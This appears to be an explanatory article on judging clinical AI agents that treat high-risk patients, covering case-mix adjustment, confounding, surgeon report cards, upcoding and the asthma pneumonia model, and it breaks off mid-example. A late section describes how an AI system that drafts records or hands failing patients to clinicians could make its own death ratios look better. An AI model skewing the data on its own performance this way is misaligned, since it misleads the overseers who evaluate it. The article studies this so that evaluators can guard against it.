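# Attributing bad outcomes to an AI system when its patients were already high-risk

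## Why a raw death rate misleads, and what has to be estimated instead

Some AI systems in hospitals and clinics predict which patients will get worse, others recommend a drug or a dose, and a few, usually called agents, manage part of a patient's care with little supervision. Many of these systems deal mostly with people who are already very ill, because a good warning or a better decision could save the most lives among them. A large share of these patients will die or suffer complications whoever looks after them. When a patient dies under the care of an AI system, the system may have caused the death, or the patient may have died of the illness anyway, and a count of deaths does not separate the two.

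The problem is much older than AI. Statisticians face it when they compare hospitals or surgeons, and epidemiologists face it when doctors give a drug mainly to the patients who most need it. Both deal with it by estimating what would have happened to the same patients under different care, which nobody can observe. A made-up example shows what goes wrong without that estimate, and how the estimate itself can go wrong.

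### A worked example

Suppose a hospital lets an AI agent manage 1,000 patients while its clinicians manage another 1,000. Staff classify each patient at admission as high-risk or low-risk. The agent receives 800 high-risk and 200 low-risk patients, and the clinicians receive 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk patients.

| | High-risk patients | Deaths | Low-risk patients | Deaths | All deaths | Crude death rate |
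|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | 800 | 144 (18%) | 200 | 2 (1%) | 146 | 14.6% |
| Clinicians | 200 | 40 (20%) | 800 | 16 (2%) | 56 | 5.6% |

The agent has a lower death rate than the clinicians among both high-risk and low-risk patients, but its overall rate, in the last column, is more than two and a half times theirs, which makes it look dangerous. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. The overall gap arises entirely because the agent has four times as many high-risk patients, who die ten times as often as low-risk patients under the clinicians' care.

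The two groups differ in their case mix, meaning the make-up of a group of patients by how sick they are and what else affects their outcomes. Such differences are routine. For example, a general practitioner and a specialist in a tertiary hospital may both manage cardiovascular risk, but the specialist typically sees more high-risk patients (van Amsterdam, 2025, *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*).

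Case-mix adjustment means comparing outcomes after allowing for the measured part of such differences. The simplest version keeps the agent's own patients and applies the clinicians' death rates to them:

expected deaths = 800 × 0.20 + 200 × 0.02 = 160 + 4 = 164

In fact 146 died. The observed-to-expected ratio is the number of deaths that occurred divided by the number expected, which here is 146 / 164 = 0.89. A ratio of 1 would mean that the agent's patients died as often as they would have under the clinicians. There were 18 fewer deaths than expected, so the agent looks slightly better than the clinicians it replaced, even though its raw death rate made it look dangerous.

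Statisticians call that calculation indirect standardisation. Direct standardisation takes one common population, here all 2,000 patients, and works out its death rate if the agent treated everybody and then if the clinicians did. Half of the 2,000 are high-risk, so each risk group, or stratum, gets a weight of one half:

agent: 0.5 × 18% + 0.5 × 1% = 9.5%

clinicians: 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%

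The agent comes out ahead again, by 1.5 percentage points, or 30 deaths among the 2,000.

The two methods agree on the direction here, but they measure different things. Susmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Doubly Robust Nonparametric Efficient Estimation for Provider Evaluation*, explain the difference in causal terms and warn against using indirect ratios to rank providers, because each provider's ratio refers to a different set of patients. If the same agent saw 200 high-risk and 800 low-risk patients, with its death rates still at 18% and 1%, 44 patients would die where the clinicians' rates predict 56, and the ratio would drop from 0.89 to 0.79. The agent would be no better with either group. The ratio would drop because more of its patients would be low-risk, and its death rate is half the clinicians' for those patients but only a tenth lower for high-risk ones. *Can we trust the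 standardized mortality ratio?* (2020) reports a related instability, in which changing the expected death rate in a single stratum can reverse which of two hospitals looks better.

### Hidden selection

Everything so far assumes that the agent's high-risk patients were as sick as the clinicians' high-risk patients. Suppose they weren't. Staff were wary of the new system, and when a high-risk patient looked unstable they kept that patient for a clinician. The agent got the steadier ones, who would have died at a rate of 15% under the clinicians instead of 20%. Nobody wrote any of this down. The calculation becomes:

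expected deaths = 800 × 0.15 + 200 × 0.02 = 120 + 4 = 124

The ratio is now 146 / 124 = 1.18, so the agent's patients suffered 22 more deaths than they would have under the clinicians. Adjusting for the recorded risk group had replaced an alarming number with a falsely reassuring ratio of 0.89, which implied 18 fewer deaths.

A small difference in risk is enough to remove the apparent benefit. If the agent's high-risk patients would have died at a rate of 17.75% under the clinicians, 2.25 percentage points below the recorded rate for their risk group, the expected deaths would be 800 × 0.1775 + 4 = 146, the same as the number observed. If staff had instead given the agent the sickest high-risk patients, with a 22% risk of death under the clinicians, the expected deaths would be 180 and the ratio 0.81, so the figure of 0.89 would understate how well the agent did.

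Epidemiologists call this distortion confounding by indication, which occurs when the reason for giving a treatment, usually severity, also affects the outcome. In the example, severity explains both why the agent has so many high-risk patients and which high-risk patients staff held back. Sorting by risk group corrects for the first effect but not the second.

The same thing happens with real data. *The Risks of Risk Assessment* (van Geloven, Keogh and colleagues, 2025) describes PREDICT, a model that estimates five-year cardiovascular risk and was built from the records of more than 400,000 people in New Zealand primary care. For a 75-year-old woman who smokes, has a systolic blood pressure of 120 and takes medication to lower it, the model estimates a risk of 15%. Changing only the medication entry to "no" lowers the estimate to 11%. This is not a reason for her to stop the medication,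 because people who take it tend to have other health problems, such as an earlier diagnosis of hypertension, that raise their risk and that the model leaves out.

An evaluator can usually measure the size of this distortion only with difficulty. *The reporting of studies conducted using observational routinely collected health data statement*, a reporting standard for studies of drugs, notes that confounding by indication has a reputation as an "intractable" bias. Its size depends on a health professional's mental prognosis for an individual patient, such as the staff's sense that a patient looked stable enough for the agent.

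### Potential outcomes and baseline risk

To say that the agent harmed anyone takes a definition of harm that doesn't depend on who happened to treat whom. The usual one relies on potential outcomes. Each patient has one outcome that would follow if the agent treated her and another that would follow if the clinicians did. Write Y(agent) = 1 if she would die under the agent and 0 if she would live, and define Y(clinicians) in the same way. The causal effect of the agent on this patient is the difference between them:

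Y(agent) − Y(clinicians)

The difference is 1 if she would die under the agent and live under the clinicians, −1 if the reverse holds, and 0 if the choice does not affect her survival. Only one of the two outcomes happens, so even complete records would not contain the other, which is called her counterfactual outcome.

The average of these differences is easier to estimate for a group. It equals the difference between the group's death rate if the agent treated everyone and its death rate if the clinicians did, and evaluators can sometimes estimate both rates without knowing both outcomes for any one person. The textbook *Causal Inference* (Hernán and Robins, 2024) demonstrates this with an imaginary family of twenty Greek gods, thirteen of whom receive heart transplants. Seven of the thirteen die, compared with three of the seven who get no transplant, so the death rate is 1.26 times as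 high among the treated. But nine of the thirteen were in critical condition, compared with three of the seven. Two thirds of the critical patients die with or without a transplant, as do a quarter of the others. Direct standardisation, which applies these rates to the whole family's mix of critical and other patients, gives a death rate of 50% with or without transplants, so the apparent harm disappears.

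Nobody disputes that 14.6% of the agent's 1,000 patients died. The disagreement is entirely about their baseline risk, meaning their chance of a bad outcome under the care they would have received without the AI system. If the figure of 164 expected deaths is right, the baseline risk is 16.4% and the agent lowered the death rate by 1.8 percentage points. If 124 is right, the baseline risk is 12.4% and the agent raised the death rate by 2.2 points.

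Baseline risk can differ widely from a patient's risk without treatment, though the two are easy to confuse. Van Geloven and colleagues give the example of QRISK3, a model of ten-year cardiovascular risk that British general practitioners use to help decide who should start taking statins. Its developers ignored that some people in their data started statins during the follow-up. A person may therefore get a low estimate because similar people went on to take the drug, and might be at considerably higher risk without it. The model estimates risk "under current care", and van Geloven and colleagues add that current care itself often lacks a clear definition. An evaluator who uses a published risk figure as a baseline has to find out what care the people in the underlying data were getting.

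### Exchangeability and overlap

Using the clinicians' 20% to fill in the missing death rate relies on exchangeability, the assumption that, given what staff measured, the compared groups would have fared alike under the same care. Here, it means that under the clinicians' care, the agent's high-risk patients would have died at the same 20% rate as the clinicians' own, and that the two groups' low-risk patients would also have died at the same rate as each other. Van Amsterdam describes much the same idea as a hope that, given enough risk factors, two patients with the same values have the same risk in any setting.

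Hidden selection breaks the assumption, because the true figure for the agent's patients is 15%. Yet both versions of the example produce the same table. Hernán and Robins explain that no test can settle whether exchangeability holds, because checking it would require the death rate the agent's patients would have had under the clinicians, which is missing. They describe a similar problem in which doctors prefer to give scarce hearts to nonsmokers and the investigators don't know it, so critical patients who receive a transplant differ from those who don't. Collecting data on smoking would correct that imbalance but would not rule out others. Allocating patients at random avoids the problem because the allocation doesn't depend on who looks steady, and in a large enough trial the groups should be similar even in respects that nobody thought to measure.

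Overlap, often called positivity, requires that every kind of patient had some chance of receiving each option being compared. The example meets this requirement as far as the recorded risk groups go, since the clinicians treated 200 high-risk patients and the agent treated 200 low-risk ones. If staff had sent all 1,000 high-risk patients to the agent, there would be no clinicians' death rate for that group. An evaluator would then have to take one from another hospital or extrapolate from a statistical model, and Susmann and colleagues caution that such extrapolation can be seriously biased. Direct standardisation needs every kind of patient in the population to have had a chance of being treated by every provider, while a comparison confined to the agent's own patients needs only clinicians who treated patients like those.

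Evaluators can often check overlap by counting, but they can't check exchangeability that way. Accounting for more facts about patients can make exchangeability more plausible but overlap harder to achieve. Suppose staff had recorded which high-risk patients looked steady. Evaluators could then see the selection, but if every steady patient had gone to the agent, the clinicians would have had none from whom to estimate the 15%. Ten yes-or-no facts define 1,024 kinds of patient, which is more than the number of patients the agent has. In practice evaluators combine many variables into a single risk score, as they do when they assess surgeons, and accept that their estimate then depends partly on the model behind the score.

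### Naming the comparator

Each of these quantities depends on the comparator, meaning what the agent replaces, which may be usual care, a clinician, an older tool or no care at all. Setting the hidden selection aside, the same agent with the same patients and the same 146 deaths can look better or worse depending on the comparator. Against the clinicians, the ratio is 0.89, a mild improvement. If 16% of the high-risk patients and 1% of the low-risk ones would have died with an older software tool, there would have been 130 deaths and the ratio is 1.12, so the agent is worse than the tool. If 30% and 3% would have died with no care at all, there would have been 246 deaths and the ratio is 0.59, a great benefit.

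Hernán and Robins call "the causal effect of aspirin" meaningless until someone specifies the contrast, such as a stated daily dose for five years against no aspirin. In *The Probability of Causation*, Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) call the alternative the "counterfactual foil" and show that there can be many. A woman who took two aspirins for a headache might otherwise have taken none, or three, or two paracetamol tablets, or gone to bed with a wet towel around her head.

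Several papers propose rules for choosing a comparator. *Counterfactual harm* (Richens, Beard and Thompson, 2022) measures the harm an agent does against a default action or policy, which might be a placebo when the question is about a medicine and standard clinical practice when it is about negligence. *Counterfactual Harm* (Sawant and Stensrud, 2025) uses the existing standard of care. Medicare's Hospital Compare, which reports death rates at American hospitals, has estimated how many of a hospital's own patients would have died had they received care at the "national level", according to *Mortality Rate Estimation and Standardization for Public Reporting* (2015). For an AI system, the most defensible comparator is usually whatever care, if any, its patients would have received without it. "No care until morning" is a fair comparator for an agent that covers nights at a clinic with no doctor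 on duty, but on a fully staffed ward it would make the agent look better than it is.

Describing the alternative to the AI as "the clinicians" may be too vague, because outcomes can depend on which clinicians treat which patients. Hernán and Robins imagine two trials of an operation with the same written protocol and the same kinds of patient. In one, high-risk patients go to experienced surgeons and almost nobody dies. In the other, patients are assigned to surgeons without regard to risk or experience, and many high-risk patients die. The use of the AI must be described just as precisely, including the software version and whether staff may overrule it. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (2026) credits Joshi and colleagues with the view that deploying a system is an intervention even if the system only makes predictions. The effect of that intervention includes whatever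 staff do in response.

There is a subtler trap in switching comparators between one evaluation and the next. Sawant and Stensrud construct a hypothetical case with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection that has not yet become active disease:

- With no treatment, one sixth of patients die within a year and the rest stay latently infected.
- With strong antibiotics, half are cured with side effects and half develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis.
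- With weak antibiotics, one sixth are cured without side effects and five sixths develop a less resistant form, which is still worse than latent infection.

Between a half and two thirds of patients would do better on strong antibiotics than on nothing, and between a half and two thirds would do better on weak antibiotics than on strong ones. Yet between two thirds and five sixths would do better on nothing than on weak antibiotics. Switching from nothing to strong antibiotics, and then from strong to weak, would therefore leave most patients worse off than no treatment, even though each switch looked harmless or better.

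A hospital that tests each new version of its software only against the previous version could end up in the same cycle. The cycle arises because counting how many patients do better or worse ignores how much better or worse each one does. Sawant and Stensrud avoid it by comparing average outcomes on a numerical scale, and on the simple scale they use for illustration, the three options tie. The cycle also can't arise when the only outcomes are death and survival, because the share of patients saved minus the share killed is then the difference between two death rates. But evaluators of medical AI often count complications as well, which makes the cycle possible.

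### Three different questions about harm

People who ask whether an AI system has harmed patients may be asking different questions, and evidence that answers one may not answer another.

Evaluators use the observed-to-expected ratio to assess whether the system harms patients on average. The average effect is the difference between the death rates the same population would have with and without the system, and a randomised trial estimates it most directly. Without a trial, an evaluator needs a comparison group, good measurements of how sick everybody was, and some reason to believe that hidden selection is small.

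An average can completely hide harm to one group of patients. In the version of the example with hidden selection, 24 more high-risk patients and 2 fewer low-risk patients die under the agent's care than would have under the clinicians'. Detecting this requires separate results and a separate baseline for each group, with enough deaths in every group to rule out chance. The low-risk group has too few, since two or fewer deaths among 200 patients with a 2% risk would occur about a quarter of the time even if the agent made no difference. The excess among high-risk patients is much harder to attribute to chance. If their baseline risk is exactly 15%, 144 or more deaths among 800 patients would occur about once in a hundred times.

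Even excellent data on groups may not be enough to tell whether the system caused a particular death. Richens and colleagues describe a disease that kills half of untreated patients, and two treatments for it. One cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the others, half of whom then die of the disease. The other cures 80% and kills 20%. Both have a death rate of 20%, so a trial comparing them would show no difference in mortality. But the first treatment causes no deaths, while a tenth of the patients who take the second die when they would have lived untreated. In Hernán and Robins's family of gods, transplants also have no effect on average, yet they kill six members who would have lived and save six who would have died. Hernán and Robins can report this only because they invented both potential outcomes for everyone.

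The probability of causation is the chance that a patient who died under the system would have survived without it. In real cases, the evidence usually gives only a range for this probability. *Bounding Causes of Effects with Mediators* (2019) finds that information about the steps between treatment and outcome can narrow the range, though sometimes only modestly. For a death under the system, those steps would include what it recommended, whether anyone acted on the recommendation and how the patient responded.

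Some auditors skip the counterfactual and judge the decision instead of the outcome. *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (2026) gives a judging model the patient's final diagnosis and has it score each decision an AI system made along the way. The score reflects the consequences a clinician could have foreseen, "rather than whether harm actually occurred". This kind of audit needs no comparison group and can identify unsafe advice before anyone dies from it. It can't show how many patients were harmed, because some bad advice does no harm and some patients die after sound advice.

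## Surgeons' death rates: how case-mix adjustment works and where it fails

Experienced heart surgeons typically get the harder cases, so their raw death rates mislead in the same way as those of an AI system that treats the sickest patients. New York State has published death rates for heart surgery, adjusted for how sick the patients were, since 1990. Cutler, Huckman and Landrum (2004), in *The Role of Information in Medical Markets*, call this the longest-standing effort to measure and report the quality of health care. It has therefore produced much evidence on how well the adjustment works and how doctors behave once they know their patients' deaths are being counted.

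### How New York came to publish the figures

In 1986 the federal agency that ran Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, published hospital death rates that made too little allowance for patients' illnesses. New York's health commissioner, David Axelrod, was also worried because death rates after coronary artery bypass surgery varied widely across the state and the available data could not explain why. The state therefore set up a registry to record each patient's risk factors, according to *The Next Generation of Physician Report Cards* (Xi, 2015). The first hospital results came out in December 1990. They identified hospitals only by number, and the names followed a day later, according to Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group. The newspaper Newsday then sued under the state's freedom of information law for individual surgeons' figures and won their release in late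 1991. At first the state collected surgeons' figures only for those with more than 200 operations in three years.

Hospitals soon restricted the privileges of surgeons who rarely did bypass surgery. Those surgeons had a combined risk-adjusted death rate of 11.9%, compared with 3.1% statewide. Between 1989 and 1992, the in-hospital death rate after bypass surgery fell from 3.52% to 2.78%. The state still releases reports on hospitals and surgeons every year, according to the University at Albany's *Cardiac Quality Improvement Initiative*.

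### From recorded illnesses to expected deaths

The made-up hospital described earlier had only two kinds of patient, so a small table was enough to work out its expected deaths. New York's registry covers roughly 40 conditions, such as diabetes, kidney failure and an earlier heart attack, and no table could hold every combination. Analysts use logistic regression instead:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

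Here p is the patient's predicted risk of death and p / (1 − p) is the odds. The x values describe the patient before the operation, and the analysts choose the values of a and the b terms that best fit the deaths in the statewide records.

A British heart centre provides a simple example. Steiner, Cook and colleagues (2000), in *Monitoring surgical performance using risk-adjusted cumulative sum charts*, used its 2,218 operations from 1992 and 1993, which 143 patients did not survive. Their model needed only one variable, the Parsonnet score, which combines age, sex, diabetes, kidney function and other facts known before surgery:

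ln(p / (1 − p)) = −3.68 + 0.077 × score

The paper prints 0.77, but only 0.077 gives the risks it reports. The predicted risk is 2.5% for a patient with a score of 0, 10.5% for a score of 20, and 86% for a score of 71, the highest in the data.

The rest is addition. Suppose a surgeon operates on 150 patients with a predicted risk of 1%, 40 with a risk of 5% and 10 with a risk of 15%:

expected deaths = 150 × 0.01 + 40 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.15 = 5

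If 8 patients die and 5 deaths were expected, the observed-to-expected ratio is 8 / 5 = 1.6. New York multiplies this ratio by the statewide death rate to get a risk-adjusted rate. If the statewide rate is 2.5%, the surgeon's risk-adjusted rate is 4%. This method compares the surgeon with average practice in the state, because the model's coefficients come from patients of surgeons across the state.

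With only 8 deaths, a ratio of 1.6 could plausibly be due to chance. An average surgeon with these 200 patients would lose 8 or more of them about one time in eight. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 0.7 to 3.2, which is compatible with both a rather good surgeon and a dreadful one. With ten times as many patients and deaths, the same ratio would have an interval of about 1.3 to 2.0, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation.

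Good results are also hard to detect when a hospital does few operations. In 2016 the average death rate was 1.67%, and the only hospital in the state that did significantly better was Lenox Hill in Manhattan, where no bypass patient died (Long Island Press, *Northwell Health Cardiac Surgery Programs Among New York's Best*, 2019). At the average rate, a hospital with average patients and average care needs about 220 operations before its chance of having no deaths drops below one in forty.

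### Following the deaths one at a time

New York released its 1999 figures in September 2002, which is too late for anyone hoping to stop a run of avoidable deaths. Steiner and colleagues designed a chart that a hospital can update after every operation, the risk-adjusted cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM. It compares two hypotheses, that patients' odds of death are what the model predicts and that they are twice as high. Each patient's score is the logarithm of how much likelier the outcome is under the second hypothesis than under the first. Doubling the odds turns a risk of p into 2p / (1 + p), so the scores work out as:

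if the patient dies: ln(2 / (1 + p))

if the patient survives: −ln(1 + p)

For a patient with a Parsonnet score of 0, death adds 0.67 and survival subtracts 0.02. For one with a score of 50, whose predicted risk is 54%, death adds only 0.26 and survival subtracts 0.43. The running total never goes below zero, so a long good spell can't build up credit that would mask a later bad one. Six invented patients show how it moves:

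| Patient | Predicted risk | Outcome | Score | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | died | +0.26 | 0.26 |
| 2 | 54% | survived | −0.43 | 0 |
| 3 | 2.5% | died | +0.67 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2.5% | survived | −0.02 | 0.65 |
| 5 | 54% | died | +0.26 | 0.91 |
| 6 | 2.5% | died | +0.67 | 1.58 |

Steiner and colleagues set the alarm at 4.5. From a starting value of zero, it would take seven consecutive deaths among the low-risk patients to trigger it, or eighteen among the high-risk ones.

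With that limit, a centre whose results haven't changed gets a false alarm about once in 9,600 operations, or once in nine years at the British centre. If the odds of death double, the alarm comes after 215 operations on average, by which time about ten extra patients would have died. A simpler chart that adds up observed minus expected deaths, set to the same rate of false alarms, takes 485 operations on average.

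The British data also show that unadjusted death rates can mislead. Trainee surgeons had a death rate of 2.5%, against 6.6% for the centre as a whole, and their unadjusted chart signalled in March 1995 that they were doing unusually well. An experienced surgeon's unadjusted chart had signalled in late 1994 that the surgeon was doing unusually badly. Both signals disappeared once the scores allowed for patients' risk. The trainees had easier cases, and they also benefited from how the centre counted deaths. When an operation ran into serious trouble, a consultant took over and the case was then counted as the consultant's, which adjusting for preoperative risk does not correct.

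### Recording more illness

A surgeon's ratio improves when fewer patients die or when staff record more illness. If the staff of the surgeon with 8 deaths start recording conditions they used to leave out, 40 of the 150 lowest-risk patients might move from a predicted risk of 1% to 5%. Expected deaths would then rise from 5 to 6.6, and the ratio would drop from 1.6 to 1.2 with no change in care. Raising predicted risk this way is usually called upcoding.

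*Report Cards on Cardiac Surgeons* (Green and Wintfeld, 1995) found that the share of New York bypass patients recorded as having chronic lung disease rose from 6.9% in 1989 to 17.4% in 1991. Lung disease can't have spread that fast. Part of the rise may have been honest, since staff fill in a form more carefully once it matters, but recording more disease raises the expected deaths either way. Because New York revises its model for each report, inflation that all hospitals share largely cancels out within a given year. However, a hospital that records more than its rivals still gains, and comparisons between years that rely on an old model become unreliable.

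Steiner and colleagues say the Parsonnet score omits lung disease and the technical difficulty of the arteries "for good reason", because both leave room for the surgeon's judgement. A surgeon could "unwittingly (or knowingly)" inflate them enough to beat the prediction every time. Leaving such factors out makes the model harder to manipulate but less fair to a surgeon whose patients really do have lung disease. Massachusetts instead has reviewers check every record with a bad outcome and a sample of the others by hand, according to *Evaluation of an automated safety surveillance system using risk adjusted sequential probability ratio testing*.

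### Turning away the sickest

A surgeon who expects the model to underrate a patient's risk can protect the ratio by declining to operate. *Is More Information Better?* (Dranove, Kessler and colleagues, 2003) cites a survey in which 63% of heart surgeons said that report cards led them to accept only healthier candidates for bypass surgery. Even if the model is right on average, a cautious surgeon has a reason to turn away high-risk patients, because a few unlucky deaths can ruin a surgeon's reputation, while a few lucky survivals improve it much less.

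Dranove and colleagues tested this with Medicare records from 1987 to 1994, comparing trends in New York and Pennsylvania, which had both introduced report cards, with trends in other states. They measured how sick patients were by what Medicare had spent on their hospital care in the previous year. Between 1990 and 1994, this spending measure fell by 7% among bypass patients in the two states and stayed flat elsewhere. Among all heart attack patients, whom hospitals can hardly refuse, it rose by similar amounts everywhere. So surgeons in New York and Pennsylvania were operating on healthier people, although the population they drew from had not become healthier.

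The report cards seemed to harm sicker patients. Among heart attack patients who had been in hospital the year before, the report cards raised readmissions for heart failure by about 2.3 percentage points, from a base of 9.4%. These patients also had more repeat heart attacks, and their mortality rose by 0.8 points in one version of the analysis but not significantly in the other. When the same researchers looked only at patients who had received a bypass, as earlier studies had, mortality appeared to fall by about one point. The report cards therefore looked beneficial when the analysis left out patients who might have needed surgery but didn't have it.

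Defenders of the programme have evidence too. A study of Medicare patients summarised in California Healthline's *CARDIAC CARE* found that deaths after bypass surgery fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationally. The share of New Yorkers who had the operation in another state dropped from 12.5% to 11.3%, which would be unlikely if surgeons were sending large numbers of patients away. But these figures leave out patients whom no surgeon accepted, and an overall fall could hide a rise among the sickest.

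Cutler and colleagues studied New York hospitals that the state had publicly identified as having high mortality. In the year after the announcement, these hospitals lost about five bypass patients a month, a tenth of their usual number, and almost all of those lost were less severe cases. The hospitals' risk-adjusted death rate fell by 1.2 percentage points from an average of 3.8%. Some of that improvement would probably have happened anyway, because hospitals listed partly through bad luck tend to look better later. The study compares hospitals within one state after the reports began, so it would miss any shift away from sick patients that all of them made together.

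The ratings do seem to be informative. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that patients who chose a top performer from the latest available report were about half as likely to die as those who chose from the bottom quarter. Luck alone would not persist from one report to the next, though unrecorded differences in patients might. Dranove and colleagues warn that they measured only short-run effects and that the long-run benefits may be large. *Public Reporting in Cardiothoracic Surgery* (Leivaditis, Mulita and colleagues, 2026), a review of the literature up to 2026, found both modest improvements in some outcomes and avoidance of high-risk cases. The evidence suggests that publishing the ratings improved some hospitals and made it harder for some very sick patients to get treatment.

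### The constant risk fallacy

Adjustment can also create a difference where none exists, even when no one manipulates the figures or turns patients away. Suppose two hospitals give identical care to 1,000 patients each. In both, 400 patients have a serious second illness and die at a rate of 10%, while the other 600 die at a rate of 2%, so each hospital has 52 deaths. But one hospital records the second illness in all 400 patients, and the other records it in only 200.

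A model fitted to both hospitals' records will estimate a risk of 10% for patients with the illness on file and 3.1% for everyone else, a group that includes 200 sick people whose illness wasn't recorded. It predicts 59 deaths at the first hospital and 45 at the second, so their ratios of actual to predicted deaths are 0.88 and 1.15. The crude death rates, 5.2% at each hospital, were the correct comparison, and the adjustment made the first hospital look good and the second look bad.

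Epidemiologists call the underlying mistake the constant risk fallacy, the assumption that a risk factor carries the same risk everywhere. The assumption can fail when hospitals record a factor differently, or when the factor indicates different levels of severity at different hospitals. For example, an emergency admission indicates grave illness at a hospital that admits only desperate cases overnight, but much less serious illness at one that admits anybody who turns up. Before adjusting for a factor, an evaluator can test whether its link with death differs between hospitals.

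In England, the argument became heated over the hospital standardised mortality ratio, an observed-to-expected ratio multiplied by 100 that covers a wide range of hospital deaths. Mohammed and colleagues called it unsafe to adjust for emergency admission and for the Charlson index, a summary of a patient's other illnesses. Aylin, Bottle and Jarman (2009), in *Monitoring mortality*, replied that Mohammed and colleagues had illustrated the resulting distortion with an extreme, artificial example, and that its size in practice is what matters. Later evidence partly supports both sides. *Did hospital mortality in England change from 2005 to 2010?* cites findings that in some hospitals patients with more of these other illnesses had a *lower* risk of death, which makes no medical sense and suggests that hospitals record these illnesses differently. It also cites a finding that leaving the illnesses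 out of the adjustment moved the ratio by more than 5 points in only 16% of hospital trusts.

### Judging an AI system the same way

An evaluator can use the same calculation for an AI system as for a surgeon, but has to be stricter about risk factors and include only facts fixed before the system first acts on a patient. Suppose an agent's dosing errors cause kidney failure in 20 patients who each had a 2% risk of death, and 6 of them die. Expected deaths were 0.4, so the ratio of observed to expected deaths is 15. If the evaluator counts kidney failure as a risk factor, and patients with kidney failure usually die at a rate of 30%, expected deaths rise to 6 and the ratio falls to 1, which hides the harm. *Comparison of the performance of the CMS Hierarchical Condition Category (CMS-HCC) risk adjuster*, a study of methods for predicting death from insurance claims, describes the usual safeguard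 of using only diagnoses made before the hospital stay began. For an agent that manages patients over weeks, the equivalent cut-off is the moment it takes over their care.

New York can fit its model to the patients of all its surgeons because each surgeon contributes a small part of the data. But if every hospital in a region runs the same AI system and the evaluator fits the model to those hospitals' current patients, expected deaths will match observed deaths however many people the system harms. The model's coefficients therefore have to come from patients treated without the AI system, either before it was introduced or somewhere comparable.

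Surgeons and their staff influence the records used to calculate their expected deaths, and an AI system may write those records itself. Software that drafts clinical notes or suggests diagnosis codes could easily be more thorough than a tired doctor. A hospital using it would then resemble the one that recorded all 400 sick patients, and its ratio of 0.88 against a rival's 1.15 would seem to prove that the system saves lives. The comparison would be wrong even if the notes were entirely accurate. Evaluators can reduce the problem by calculating risk from information the system can't affect, such as age, laboratory results from before it took over and diagnoses that predate its introduction. They can also have a sample of records from both groups recoded by people who don't know which patients the system treated. The sample has to include survivors, as it does in Massachusetts, because finding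 overlooked illness only in the patients who died would raise expected deaths and make the system look safer than it is.

Evaluations also need a rule for whose record each outcome counts toward. Many AI agents hand a patient over to a clinician when things go wrong, much as the British trainees did. If the patient then dies and the death counts against the clinician, the agent will look better than it should and the clinician worse. Assigning each outcome to whoever was in charge of the patient at the start removes that distortion and also counts a late or botched handover against the agent.

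## The pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk

The expected deaths in an evaluation come from a model of earlier patients' outcomes, and those outcomes depended partly on how doctors treated the patients. If doctors gave one group unusually intensive care, the model will underestimate how dangerous the illness is for similar patients. The best-known example comes from a 1990s American project that tried to predict which people with pneumonia could safely stay at home.

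### The project and its assumption

*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) used the records of 14,199 adults treated for pneumonia at 78 hospitals in the late 1980s. About 11% of them died. The company MediQual had collected the records mainly to calculate hospital death rates adjusted for how sick the patients were, much as New York did for heart surgery. The researchers fitted eight kinds of model, including logistic regression, a neural network and a program that learned if-then rules. They fitted the models to 9,847 of the patients, using up to 46 facts about each one, and tested them on the other 4,352.

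The researchers took the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many died. When they selected about 30% of the patients this way, fewer than 1.5% of those selected died, for each of the eight models. The models' death rates stayed within one percentage point of each other whether the researchers selected 10% of the patients or 60%.

*The Use of Misclassification Costs To Learn Rule-based Decision Support Models* (Ambrosino, Buchanan and colleagues, 1995) describes the program that learned rules. One of its rules rated patients as low-risk if they were under 23 and their blood oxygen was above a certain level. The project's clinicians wanted the death rate among patients rated low-risk to be no more than about 1%. One version of the program met that target. It rated 1,521 of the test patients as low-risk, and 15 of them died.

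Everyone in these records had been in hospital, though, and the project was meant to identify patients who could stay at home. Both papers acknowledge that this required assuming patients with a very low risk of death in hospital would also have a very low risk at home.

### What the models learned about asthma

The 1997 paper mentions asthma only as one of the 46 variables. The story became known through *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015), whose first author had worked on the original project. On one of the project's datasets, the program had learned that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than others. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the data was real. According to Caruana and colleagues, hospitals usually sent these patients straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that their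 death rate fell below the average.

Caruana and colleagues don't report how many asthma patients went to intensive care, so their explanation is plausible but unproven. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also appear to lower the risk of death in the 14,199 records. The researchers suspect that patients with these conditions get earlier and more aggressive care, which may also be true of asthma patients. Either way, a doctor who sent asthma patients home because of their low predicted risk would take away the care that had kept their risk low.

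Testing the models on patients held back from training could not expose the problem. Those patients came from the same hospitals and had received the same kind of care, so rating asthma patients as low-risk made a model's predictions more accurate on this test.

The project had planned a clinical trial, and the neural network was the obvious candidate. The usual measure of how well a model ranks patients is the AUC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen patient who died as riskier than a randomly chosen survivor, with ties counting as half. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network had an AUC of 0.86 and logistic regression had 0.77. On the 14,199 admissions, the neural network led by only about 0.02. The team still chose logistic regression.

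The logistic regression model had also learned to predict lower risk for patients with asthma, but anyone could see its coefficient for asthma and change it. The team could have repaired the neural network too, for example by retraining it without the asthma patients, but they were more worried about patterns they didn't know about. If hospitals also treated pregnant women with pneumonia aggressively, the network might have learned to predict lower risk for them, and nobody could have found that pattern by inspecting the network.

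### Which treatment the risk refers to

This is confounding by indication in the training data. Asthma prompts intensive care, which prevents deaths, so in a model that omits this care, asthma itself appears to lower the risk of death. Like QRISK3, the pneumonia model estimates what van Geloven and colleagues call risk "under current care", which for asthma patients usually included intensive care.

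Using that figure for patients who would otherwise have received different care makes the expected deaths wrong. Suppose that 5% of asthma patients die in intensive care and 20% would die on an ordinary ward, while 11% of other pneumonia patients die on an ordinary ward. An AI agent runs such a ward in a small hospital that has no intensive care unit. It treats 100 patients with asthma, of whom 14 die, and 900 without, of whom 96 die. An evaluator who borrows a model from large hospitals calculates:

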